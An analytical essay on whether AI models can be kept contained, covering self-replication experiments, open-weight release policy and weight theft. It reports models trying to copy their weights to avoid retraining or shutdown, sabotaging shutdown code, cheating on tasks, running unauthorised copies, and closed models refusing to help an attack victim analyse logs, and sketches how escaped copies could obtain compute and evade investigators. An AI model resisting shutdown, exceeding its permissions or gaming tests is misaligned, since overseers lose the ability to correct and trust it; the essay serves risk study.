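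They then tested whether models could spread across eight cloud machines configured to resemble Android devices. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it was installing a model with 8 billion parameters rather than a copy of itself, which has 753 billion and is far too large for a television box. The models small enough for such devices could do many of the steps separately but couldn't complete the whole sequence.

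Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. Their own software launched the agents, they told the agents to spread, and the target machines didn't require a password. Kurtzer is right that the experiment didn't test whether the agents could break into machines. It provides better evidence about installation, which is difficult because every type of device needs a different set-up. In a separate test, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

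The copies could also learn from one another without retraining. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026. That is plausible, because Qwen3.8 27B scored within a point of GLM-5.2 on a general index in August. But small models tend to do worse on long tasks than such scores suggest, and a real device would at least sometimes require a password.

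### Would a model try?

Air and colleagues describe several earlier studies in which models tried to copy themselves without a direct order, mostly in situations designed to provoke it. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, it tried to take its weights elsewhere in 35–80% of trials, against 0.5% in a comparison group. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning of a plan to replace them. Pan and colleagues saw similar attempts when a model working on another task discovered a plan to shut it down.

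Other tests have found related behaviour. Some models sabotaged the code meant to shut them down, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

Such results are easy to overinterpret. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, put agents in charge of an online service and told them to keep it available while an automated process kept removing the running copies. Of 21 model set-ups, 18 launched at least one extra copy in some runs. Only seven ever went further and moved the service to a new deployment that the process didn't control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most often, in 70% of runs.

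The instruction never mentioned copying, but a human engineer with the same job would also have added capacity. The result is better evidence that models will copy themselves to finish a task than that they will do so to survive. Copying to finish a task could still threaten containment. Some agents launched many more copies than the service needed and still failed to protect it.

The same motive could arise inside an AI company. Robert Wiblin discusses a METR report on "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run inside the company without permission. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Wiblin attributes this to developers rewarding models for going to great lengths to solve a problem, or to convince people they have solved it. Extra computing power helps with hard problems, so an agent could have a reason to start unauthorised copies even if it doesn't care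 what happens to it afterwards.

As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. It has since seen agents take unsanctioned actions online during tests, which Scientific American covered in August 2026. Public accounts of those tests, and of the attack on Hugging Face by agents trying to beat a test, mention no copying of weights. But the 2026 incidents make the December finding slightly less reassuring, because they show agents breaking into other systems without anyone asking them to.

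A criminal group or a government can tell an open-weight model to spread, so it hardly matters whether the model would try on its own. Air and colleagues treat instructed spreading as a separate danger from a model acting on its own initiative. Whether a model would try unprompted matters much more for a closed model, since its developer is unlikely to order it to leave.

### Could the copies stay running?

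An escaped copy needs hardware, which it can rent or steal. Renting is cheap for a small model. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, the GPU that ran Qwen3.6 27B, at $1–2 an hour, or roughly $720–1,440 for 30 days. A copy that earned more than that, honestly or through fraud, could cover its own rent and eventually that of a second copy.

People who doubt that copies could do this point out that payments leave a trail. Even if the police can't stop an AI from committing fraud, they can make a server rental company close the AI's account. Each additional copy creates more accounts, transactions and network traffic for investigators to find.

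People who take the danger more seriously reply that some rental companies barely check who their customers are. An AI could also recruit people to buy GPUs in shops, or set up a sham company to order them. If its copies worked in dozens of separate groups that shared no accounts, finding one group wouldn't lead investigators to the rest. Criminal hacking networks have survived for years in a similar way. The Institute's 2025 results give this side some support, because models did best on the simplified tests of getting money and computing power.

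Stealing hardware avoids the payments, but the owner may notice that someone else is using an expensive server. In the Palisade tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. Companies typically take 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure cited by Air and colleagues. At a success rate of one in three, a copy would need up to three hours to produce another. Unlimited doubling at that rate would turn one copy into a million in 60 hours. Real growth would probably end far sooner, when the copies ran out of badly protected GPU servers, and nobody knows how many of those exist.

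Household devices are far more numerous, but the spread would be slower. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would grow from one to 2 million in about two months. That would give defenders time to react, although many cheap devices never receive security updates and their owners seldom check what is running on them. Criminals have already hijacked devices on this scale without AI. The Kimwolf network reached more than 2 million devices, many of them television boxes, according to 华尔街见闻.

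No published experiment has tested whether AI copies can survive while skilled people hunt for them. In the Institute's 2025 tests, keeping access to a machine was among the models' weakest categories, and the newer experiments ended before any defender got involved. A few copies could probably survive for a long time in places where nobody looks, as ordinary malware does, but a large number would be harder to hide.

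### Could they compete?

Even copies that survived might have little computing power. Zhou and Freeman estimate, according to 华尔街见闻, that 2 million hijacked devices would have about as much useful computing power as 40 H100s. Anyone could rent that much for $80 an hour, or about $1,900 a day, at the $2 per GPU per hour that Hyperstack charged for running Kimi K3. By comparison, Anthropic spends about $109 million a day on computation and infrastructure.

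Sceptics argue from numbers like these that escaped AIs would soon be obsolete. Companies keep training better models, and the escaped copies would have to improve themselves just as fast with a tiny fraction of the hardware to keep up. The companies' newer models could also help find the escaped copies.

The main reply is that if governments decided to slow AI development because it had become too dangerous, lawful companies would have to obey, but escaped copies could keep working on their own successors. Sceptics answer that governments able to agree on such a slowdown could also keep most chips away from the copies. That would limit how many copies could run, but it might not eliminate them, because authorities can find a human-run AI project through its employees, and an escaped AI may have no employees.

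Anthropic and OpenAI have both given self-replication a lower priority in their safety rules. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a model's release.

The sceptics have the better case that escaped copies could not overtake the leading companies under present conditions. But a network with the computing power of 40 H100s could still steal passwords, commit fraud and spend weeks probing other machines. The damage would depend mainly on how capable a model it could run.

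### Small open models and large closed ones

The models best able to spread are small, and the models with the most dangerous abilities are mostly large and closed. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. With such a model stored at 8 bits per parameter, the comparison looks like this:

| | Qwen3.6 27B | A closed model with 5 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
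| Where the weights are | Public download sites | The developer's servers |
| Size of the weights | 27 GB | 5,000 GB |
| Time to copy at 100 MB a second | Under 5 minutes | About 14 hours |
| H100s needed to hold them | 1 | 63 |
| Rent at $2 per GPU an hour | $2 | $126 |

Qwen3.6 27B's weights are public, so it can be copied to a new machine without escaping anyone's control or transferring its weights from the old one. In some of the Palisade runs, agents worked out that the weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it.

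A closed model would first have to reach its own weights, which the developer can keep on machines that the model's agents can't access. It would then have to move them out unnoticed. If it sent them at a hundredth of the speed in the table to avoid attention, the transfer would take 58 days. Large transfers between servers are routine at an AI company, so size alone might not alert anyone, but 5,000 GB leaving the company's network should be easier to spot.

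The model would also need somewhere to run. Far fewer places have 63 connected H100s than have one, and the owner of a large cluster is likely to notice someone else using it. The model could spread itself across several smaller servers, but it would run more slowly and stop working if it lost one of them. It might also need the developer's own serving software.

A closed model that couldn't take its weights could still leave a weaker model running in its place. Air and colleagues mention that it might train a smaller model to imitate it, or use an existing one. In their tests, Opus 4.6, acting under instruction, installed an existing model, Qwen3.5 122B, on the servers it broke into. The substitute could continue pursuing the same goal after the developer shut down the original, but it would have only the abilities of a model that people could already download.

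An agent can also spread without copying model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and some open-source software that sends requests to a hosted model. Copying the files is enough to copy the agent. Such agents could become a nuisance like computer viruses and be just as hard to remove. As long as they depend on a closed model, its developer can cut off the accounts they use, but they can avoid this by switching to an open-weight model on a machine they control.

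### When self-exfiltration matters most

An escape does the most damage to containment when no comparable model is publicly available. If Claude Opus 4.6 had copied itself out of Anthropic in March 2026, its skill at short hacking exercises would have been outside Anthropic's control about three months before GLM-5.2 matched it. If it escaped today, anyone could already have downloaded a model with that skill. Anthropic would still lose control of a model, and the escaped copy might do harm, but so could an open model that someone set loose on purpose.

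The same reasoning applies to Mythos Preview, since comparable open models arrived about five months after its announcement in April. An escape in April would have removed most of defenders' time to prepare, especially if the model had published its own weights or passed them to other people. By October, an escape would have added much less to what attackers could do.

How much time defenders could lose to an escape therefore depends on the capability lag for the ability in question. That lag may be longest for models that developers keep entirely for internal use, which are also the models most likely to be able to escape.

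## Can governments or developers stop the release of dangerous open-weight models?

A developer can keep a model's weights private, and a government can order companies under its authority to do the same, but neither can stop a developer in another country from publishing an equivalent model. In 2026 the United States applied export controls to particular AI models for the first time, and China proposed controls of its own. There is no public record of either government blocking the release of a leading open-weight model.

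### American controls on closed models

American policy at first did not restrict published weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which set conditions for exporting advanced AI chips and the weights of certain closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule broadly exempted models with public weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect.

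On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check every customer's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). By the end of the month, the government had authorised access for specific trusted partners.

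The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use it, and advertised it as a model without borders. A developer can't prepare a release like that in a day, though Lawfare, a legal publication, calls it the market's reply. GLM-5.2 was also no substitute for the models Anthropic had withdrawn, because its hacking skills only matched those of older Claude models. The order did keep some abilities out of reach for a while, but only because Anthropic still held the weights.

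### The dispute over Chinese open models

That summer, some administration officials suggested they would soon restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American ones. Technology companies campaigned against the idea. Their July letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open weights encourage competition, lower costs and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. NVIDIA sells the chips that open models run on, so it has a financial stake in the outcome. The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer can't control them after release.

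Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees with the companies that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that they went too far if they wanted open models exempt from all risk rules. The dispute seems to have died down without a ban. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out.

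The Trump administration has drawn up a framework for AI models but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes it as a de facto licensing system. The president issued an executive order on AI innovation and security in June, but by mid-October outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it. A large company that talks to officials every week may know where it stands, but a university or small company that wants to publish a capable model has no public rule to check.

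### What export controls can reach

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, so the American government can use them on an American developer that hasn't yet published its model. After publication, the developer can no longer withhold the model, and American export rules generally exempt software that is already publicly available. The rules also have little direct effect on a model that a Chinese company trained and published in China.

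Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. These would have to be resources that stay scarce after a release, such as chips, rented computing power and technical help that the developer hasn't published. The US government could also forbid American companies to supply a particular Chinese developer. That might slow the developer's next model, but the current one would stay online.

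Stopping Americans from using a Chinese model would require a different legal power. The Commerce Department can prohibit dealings in technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar ban could keep Chinese models out of American banks, hospitals and cloud services, but it would hardly affect criminals, who are already breaking the law and can download the weights from abroad. A ban would therefore reduce American dependence on Chinese technology much more than it would reduce misuse.

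### Do weights count as speech?

An American developer could challenge a ban on publication under the First Amendment. The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the government once controlled as a weapon. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the government couldn't make him get a licence first. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

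Weights are a harder case than source code, which people write and read. A training process produces weights, and nobody can read Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters as an argument. The judges in Bernstein's case left open whether the protection for source code extends to the compiled code that computers run. A court might decide that publishing weights is more like distributing a tool, and allow a narrow restriction that serves an important public interest. It might instead treat weights as scientific work, since researchers study them. The government would then find it hard to defend a system of advance permission, especially one with secret criteria.

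Americans also have some right to receive foreign publications, which the Supreme Court recognised in a 1965 case about communist propaganda sent through the post. But in 2025 the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, largely because of the data TikTok collected on its users. That reasoning doesn't fit a downloaded model very well, since it can run without sending any data to China.

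### China's position

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China (Hedlin, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026), so the Chinese government's decisions affect the world's supply more than the US government's do. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open*, 2026).

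Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and hasn't settled how to balance them. Many people took Xi's phrase about open source as a promise that open releases would continue, but his next point was about risk and "controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before modern language models existed. The government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Since it let them release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, officials presumably thought the risk of those models acceptable.

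Chinese developers have had practical reasons to publish their model weights. Open release wins a start-up attention from investors and recruits. It also suits companies that lack the chips to serve many users while training their next model. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, add that Chinese models are cheaper to train, partly because of distillation, and that free models undermine American companies' revenue. The government gains prestige and influence abroad. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* links the policy of open release to official promises to help developing countries build their own AI.

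Most of these reasons could weaken. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that some Chinese developers were already keeping their newest weights private by April 2026, because they couldn't keep giving away models that cost so much to train. A company with paying customers and enough chips to serve them has less to gain from publishing its weights. Commercial pressure could reduce Chinese open-weight releases even if the government did nothing.

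In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. FDD (2026), another think tank, describes milder limits, with simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones.

On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted exports. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, sets out the criteria for large models, as a social media account linked to the state broadcaster explained them:

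- more than 10^26 operations of training computation
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten in the world

A model trained on what China calls "important data" would face restrictions whatever its size, and one trained on "core data" could not leave the country. Kimi K3 is over the size limit. The capability test covers the top ten models, and a model drops out of that group as others overtake it, so the rule could delay a model that meets only this test rather than restrict it permanently.

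AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts foreign customers' access through websites, apps and APIs, as well as anything already public, and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. The American order of June, by contrast, restricted access to models that never left Anthropic's servers. If the draft becomes final, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell access abroad than to publish their best weights, which gives them another reason to keep their models closed.

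Fear of cyberattacks is part of the motive. In August, Webster thought this more likely to prompt a clampdown than fear of dissidents, whom the government can already trace online. The ministry has since mentioned systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities. A general coding model can do both, so the draft's effect depends heavily on which models officials decide it covers. Export controls can't contain GLM-5.3 because anyone can already download it.

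CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a possible shift in China's long embrace of open models. Early results suggest that open releases are continuing. Exporters had to begin registering certain transfers on 16 October, before the rules were final, and within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had permission for open-source release, according to the same state-linked account. Moonshot, which the account didn't mention, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, which became the strongest open model in the world. Still, Chinese companies must now go through a government office before some releases, and that office could become stricter without a new law.

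### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't ban open-weight models. It exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but the exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold that are similarly capable.

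The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU, whether or not they publish the weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

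The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order is effective for a hosted model but does little about weights that people have already downloaded. European law can therefore do most before publication, by making a developer show that it has dealt with the risks. Amazon or Meta would take the threat of a fine seriously because they earn so much in Europe, but a Chinese start-up with no European office might not.

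### The weakest-link argument

The usual objection to these rules is that one permissive country can undermine them. If a developer anywhere publishes a capable model, anyone can get it, however careful other developers were. If ten developers can each build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding it back for a year, the chance that all ten do so is about 35%.

This argument is correct that holding back a model can't permanently keep its abilities from the public, but people often wrongly conclude that holding back achieves nothing. The public gets an ability when the first model with it is released, so the developer that would have been first can delay access until the second developer publishes. Restraint by any other developer doesn't change the date.

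Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026 give a rough idea of the time at stake. They show how far the best open model trailed closed models on a general index, and what would have been left if one country had published nothing:

| Country that withholds its models | Best open model left | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| United States | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
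| China | Amazon's Ergo, or something better from a third country | Up to 177 days |

On this measure, an American ban on open releases would have gained no time, while a Chinese ban could have gained up to 84 days. The Chinese ban could have gained more if American developers learn from Chinese open models, because Ergo might have been weaker without them. The gain could also differ for hacking, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models in October.

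A twelve-week delay is useful to a software company that can fix its flaws quickly, but of little use to a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated in years. It also makes people who would have used the model for ordinary purposes wait. A delay makes most sense for the first model with a new and dangerous ability, and little sense once several others have it.

The table covers only models that someone chose to publish. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the lag would disappear immediately. Rules against publishing the strongest models would change little for American companies today, since they aren't publishing them, but would guard against a company changing its mind.

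### Licences, hosting sites and cloud providers

After a release, other companies can still affect how many people use the model and how easily. Licences are the weakest of these controls, because they work only if the developer can find and sue the user.

Hosting sites can do more, because most people get open models from a few of them, such as Hugging Face. These sites could refuse to carry a dangerous model or remove altered versions that have no safeguards. This would put off casual users and make the model harder for other software to find. It wouldn't stop determined people, who could use a Chinese site or share the files directly. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly online.

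Cloud providers can do the most to restrict the largest models, because few people can run those on their own hardware. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to act, and that governments should drop export controls that don't achieve their aims. These firms can do less about someone who rents bare machines and runs the model privately, and nothing about models small enough to run on a gaming card.

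All three controls limit the number of people and copies, but none of them can make the ability private again.

### How far should restrictions go?

People in this debate disagree mainly about what should happen to the most capable open-weight models. Few want to ban all open-weight models or to have no rules.

One group would allow publication unless tests show that a model crosses a danger threshold, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. This would not restrict the great majority of open models, but test results can go out of date after release. The threshold would also need regular revision, because withholding a model does little good when equally dangerous ones are already public.

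Tech Policy Press instead proposes requiring every developer to reduce its model's risks to an acceptable level, whether or not it publishes the weights. This could have the same effect on open models, though it sounds more lenient towards them. If a model is acceptably safe only with filters and monitoring, its developer couldn't publish the weights and still meet the standard.

Others prefer staged release. Özcan and colleagues reject a simple choice between open and closed, and Z.ai's gradual release of GLM-5.3 shows that a commercial developer can release a model in stages. Each stage gives testers and defenders some time while the developer can still change its plans. But staging helps only if bad test results can stop the next stage. A company under pressure from shareholders, such as Z.ai, will find it hard to cancel a launch it has already announced. And if approved users get the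 weights themselves, any of them can leak the model, as happened with Llama.

Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because it will otherwise leave the field to China. Just Security warns that shutting down American open models probably wouldn't slow Chinese progress and would push users towards Chinese models. Governments, universities and start-ups that can't afford to build their own models will use whatever is available. A legal safe harbour could support American models by giving developers who test a model properly and meet set standards some protection from lawsuits and penalties if somebody later misuses it.

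A safe harbour could improve the models that law-abiding people use. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because an attacker can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards, and Chinese models would still be available. It also risks protecting developers who had passed an outdated test. It is easier to justify as a way to keep good developers publishing than as a way to contain dangerous abilities.

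Some opponents of restriction go further and say that it makes people less safe. Truth on the Market argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. The June order on Anthropic's models gives this some support. It was meant to keep hacking abilities from foreigners, but American security teams couldn't use the models either while they were shut off. Restrictions also concentrate powerful AI in a few companies and governments, which is dangerous.

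This objection is strongest when attackers have an equivalent model anyway, because a restriction then takes the model away only from people who obey it. It is much weaker for an ability that nobody has published, because withholding the ability also keeps it from attackers. The developer can give trusted defenders access in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The objection is weakest for biological weapons, because defenders can't release a vaccine as quickly as a software company can release a fix.

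On current evidence, the case for briefly withholding the first open model with a dangerous new ability is reasonable, but the case for restricting models that only match what people can already download is poor. American rules alone can't secure even that brief delay while Chinese developers lead in open weights. But only a few companies can build models at this level, and most of them are American or Chinese, so an agreement between the two governments would cover nearly all of them. In September 2026, according to AsiaOne, the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. This is far from a joint rule on releases, but it gives them a place to discuss one.

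## How likely is containment to end, and by which route?

Containment will probably end within about a year for most of what today's publicly available closed models can do, because another developer will publish the weights of an equivalent model. Theft of a model's weights is less likely, though it could also expose models that companies have never released. A model copying itself off the servers is less likely still, on current evidence.

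### Which ability, by when, and how many copies?

How likely containment is to end depends on the capability. Containment of Mythos Preview's skill at building complete attacks had more or less ended by autumn 2026, when people could download GLM-5.3. Claude Fable 5.2 was the best public closed model in early December, and an open model should match it during 2027 if the lag between closed and open models stays between three and ten months. For an ability that exists only in a company's internal models, outsiders can't even tell when the lag began.

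Whether containment has ended also depends on how many copies of a model someone needs to run. Publishing the weights lets anyone with a suitable server run the model, but only a state or a large company could afford to run 10,000 agents. Two people who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether containment is over, if one is worried about a ransomware gang and the other about a secret AI research programme.

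Forecasters in 2026 mostly addressed parts of the question. Dborin wrongly projected parity by 3 December. In August, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. GLM-5.3 arrived within weeks. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) about a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He thought that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The agents he had in mind would start out on a developer's own servers, so restricting open weights wouldn't prevent this.

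### Is control already futile?

Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security) that all attempts at control are futile, including limiting models to selected users, export controls on models and chips, kill switches and a pause in research. Most such measures apply in only one country, and most don't affect models that people run on their own machines. Schneier put any American technical lead at "a few months' worth" and wanted policy to turn to defence.

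He was about right on the size of the lead, but he overstated what open models could do in July. He wrote that Kimi K3 rivalled its American competitors and that lots of models could have done what OpenAI's did. His evidence was that the Czech company Aisle had reproduced Mythos's results at finding vulnerabilities, using a smaller model with more sophisticated software around it. But finding a vulnerability is only one stage of an attack, and Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at the later stages. His claim about open models has become more accurate with GLM-5.3.

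A lead of a few months can still be useful, because defenders who get a model five months before attackers can use it to find and fix flaws first. Schneier's remedy of giving defenders the best AI partly depends on such a lead, since defenders get no head start if attackers can download the same model on the same day.

Schneier has a better case against restrictions that hinder the wrong people. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and Opus refused to analyse the logs of the attack, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. The safeguards slowed the victim but did not hinder the attackers, which were OpenAI's own agents running with reduced safeguards.

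His argument is mainly about hacking, where a software company can often fix a flaw quickly. But according to The Decoder, Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building defences would take years even in the best case. A few months' delay wouldn't be enough to prepare, but turning to defence wouldn't solve the problem either, so giving up on control early would be a worse mistake for biology than for hacking.

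### Would the leading companies give warning?

Some safety researchers think loss of control is mainly a problem for the leading companies, which should encounter dangerous behaviour first and can warn everyone else. In Astral Codex Ten's version of this argument, closed models have been about six months ahead of open ones for several years, so if the closed models are aligned, there will be six months to prepare before open models become equally dangerous. The stronger closed models could then help with defence.

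The attack on Hugging Face supports part of this, since it began inside a leading company and mostly involved an unreleased model. Dillingham argues in *Control Failure* that the most capable and least restricted systems exist inside the laboratories before they become products, so outsiders need to watch the companies continuously. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would set a baseline of two audits a year. An open-weight equivalent of a new model could appear between audits.

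The LessWrong post *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025) raised four objections to relying on the leading companies, including that they have become more secretive and commercial and might not report a serious problem. They have reported more than the post feared, but slowly. An OpenAI agent reached the internet on 26 May, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Those eight weeks would use up almost a third of a six-month lead. OpenAI has admitted that some early signs should have led to a faster response, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). The company seems to have been slow mostly because it didn't understand what its agents were doing, and a promise to report problems wouldn't have helped with that.

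Secrecy is still a problem, though. Anthropic let METR study its work for about 11 weeks in 2026, but kept the right to remove material from the public report. *研究显示美企AI模型能力加速提升* (Wu, 2026) reports that METR's researchers thought Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that was most useful for reaching a conclusion.

The post also objected that people have not agreed on what would count as a serious warning. That still seems right, because OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after an alert in June, and outsiders later disagreed about whether the year's incidents came mainly from the models' behaviour or from badly configured tests.

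Later events support the third objection most clearly. The post predicted that other developers would keep publishing even if one company raised the alarm. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

The fourth objection was that governments had not committed to restricting open models with dangerous abilities. China has since drafted controls, but open releases have continued. Even Dario Amodei, the best-known industry figure to warn about open-weight risks, said in July that he had "never advocated" a general ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

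The closed companies have stayed ahead, as the optimists expected, but their warnings have been late and have led to little action on open models. Astral Codex Ten predicts that governments will act after the first small disaster, and argues that there is little point in pushing for a ban before then. This is plausible for hacking, since AI-assisted crime would probably do visible damage well before it brought down the internet. But a ban at that point couldn't recall the model that caused the disaster. And bioterrorism is so rare that AI might improve enormously between attempts, leaving no small disaster to learn from. The essay acknowledges this risk, but predicts that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly.

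### Comparing the routes

Developers have already published model weights many times, and each release gives everyone access at once. Theft and self-exfiltration can happen against the developer's wishes, and neither depends on a rival being able to build an equivalent model.

An example with invented numbers shows how the routes combine. Suppose that in a given year, publication of an equivalent model has a 70% chance of making some ability public, theft has a 10% chance, and self-exfiltration has a 3% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

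1 − (0.30 × 0.90 × 0.97) = 0.74

Independent training has no figure of its own because it is already part of the 70%. Somebody has to train the equivalent model before anyone can publish it. Changing the assumptions gives:

| Illustrative assumptions | Chance within a year |
|---|---|
| Publication 70%, theft 10%, self-exfiltration 3% | 74% |
| Self-exfiltration removed | 73% |
| Theft removed | 71% |
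| Publication halved to 35% | 43% |
| Theft raised to 30% | 80% |
| Publication halved and theft raised to 30% | 56% |
| Publication cut to 5% | 17% |

Preventing self-exfiltration would lower the total by only about 0.8 percentage points. It makes a difference only in the 27% of cases where neither publication nor theft would have made the ability public, and self-exfiltration has a 3% chance of happening in those cases. If the chance of publication fell to 5%, preventing self-exfiltration would lower the total by 2.6 points. Guarding one model is therefore more useful when other developers are less likely to publish models with the same ability.

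Even halving publication would mostly delay the end of containment. If the yearly chances stayed the same from year to year, the chance of containment ending within two years would be 93% in the original case and 68% with publication halved.

The routes are not really independent, but with these numbers, dependence alone can't move the total outside the range from 70% to 83%. The total would be 70% if theft and self-exfiltration happened only in years when somebody published an equivalent model anyway, and 83% if no two routes ever occurred in the same year.

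Dependence matters more when closing one route makes another more attractive. If governments stopped publication, people who wanted the ability would have more reason to steal it. In the table, halving the chance of publication lowers the total to 43%, but if the chance of theft rose to 30% in response, the total would be 56%. Blocking distillation could also encourage theft, because a developer that can no longer learn from a rival's outputs may try to get the weights instead. According to Anthropic, distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not level with them.

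The example also assumes that any thief would make the weights public. A government that stole them would probably keep them secret. If only one theft in five led to public release, the 10% probability for theft would fall to 2%, and the total would fall from 74% to 71%. Criminals would be less likely to get the model, but a hostile government that stole it would still have it.

### How secure are the weights?

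Few thefts of AI models are on record. According to RAND, a research organisation, at least one leading model, and perhaps two, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. Today's closed developers guard their models much more closely than Meta guarded the first Llama, which it sent to outside researchers, but today's models are also worth far more to a thief.

AI 2027's *Security Forecast* grades a developer's defences on five levels, based on the attackers they can withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. To reach a level, a developer must have a 95% chance of defeating an attacker of the matching strength that spends up to two months trying to steal the weights. A developer that only just met this standard and faced a new, independent attempt every two months would have about a 26% chance of losing its weights within a year. This figure illustrates a weakness in the standard more than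 it estimates the real risk, because few attackers of the top grade exist and they may not try that often.

Forecasts for 2026 differed widely. In May, traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, put the chance at 41% that Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose a theft of its model weights by the end of the year, though one trader calculated 18%. A theft that went unnoticed or unannounced would count as "no". On Metaculus, a forecasting site, 14 people put the chance at 7% that someone would confirm by the same date that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had taken weights from OpenAI. Neither forecast is strong evidence, but both groups took the possibility seriously.

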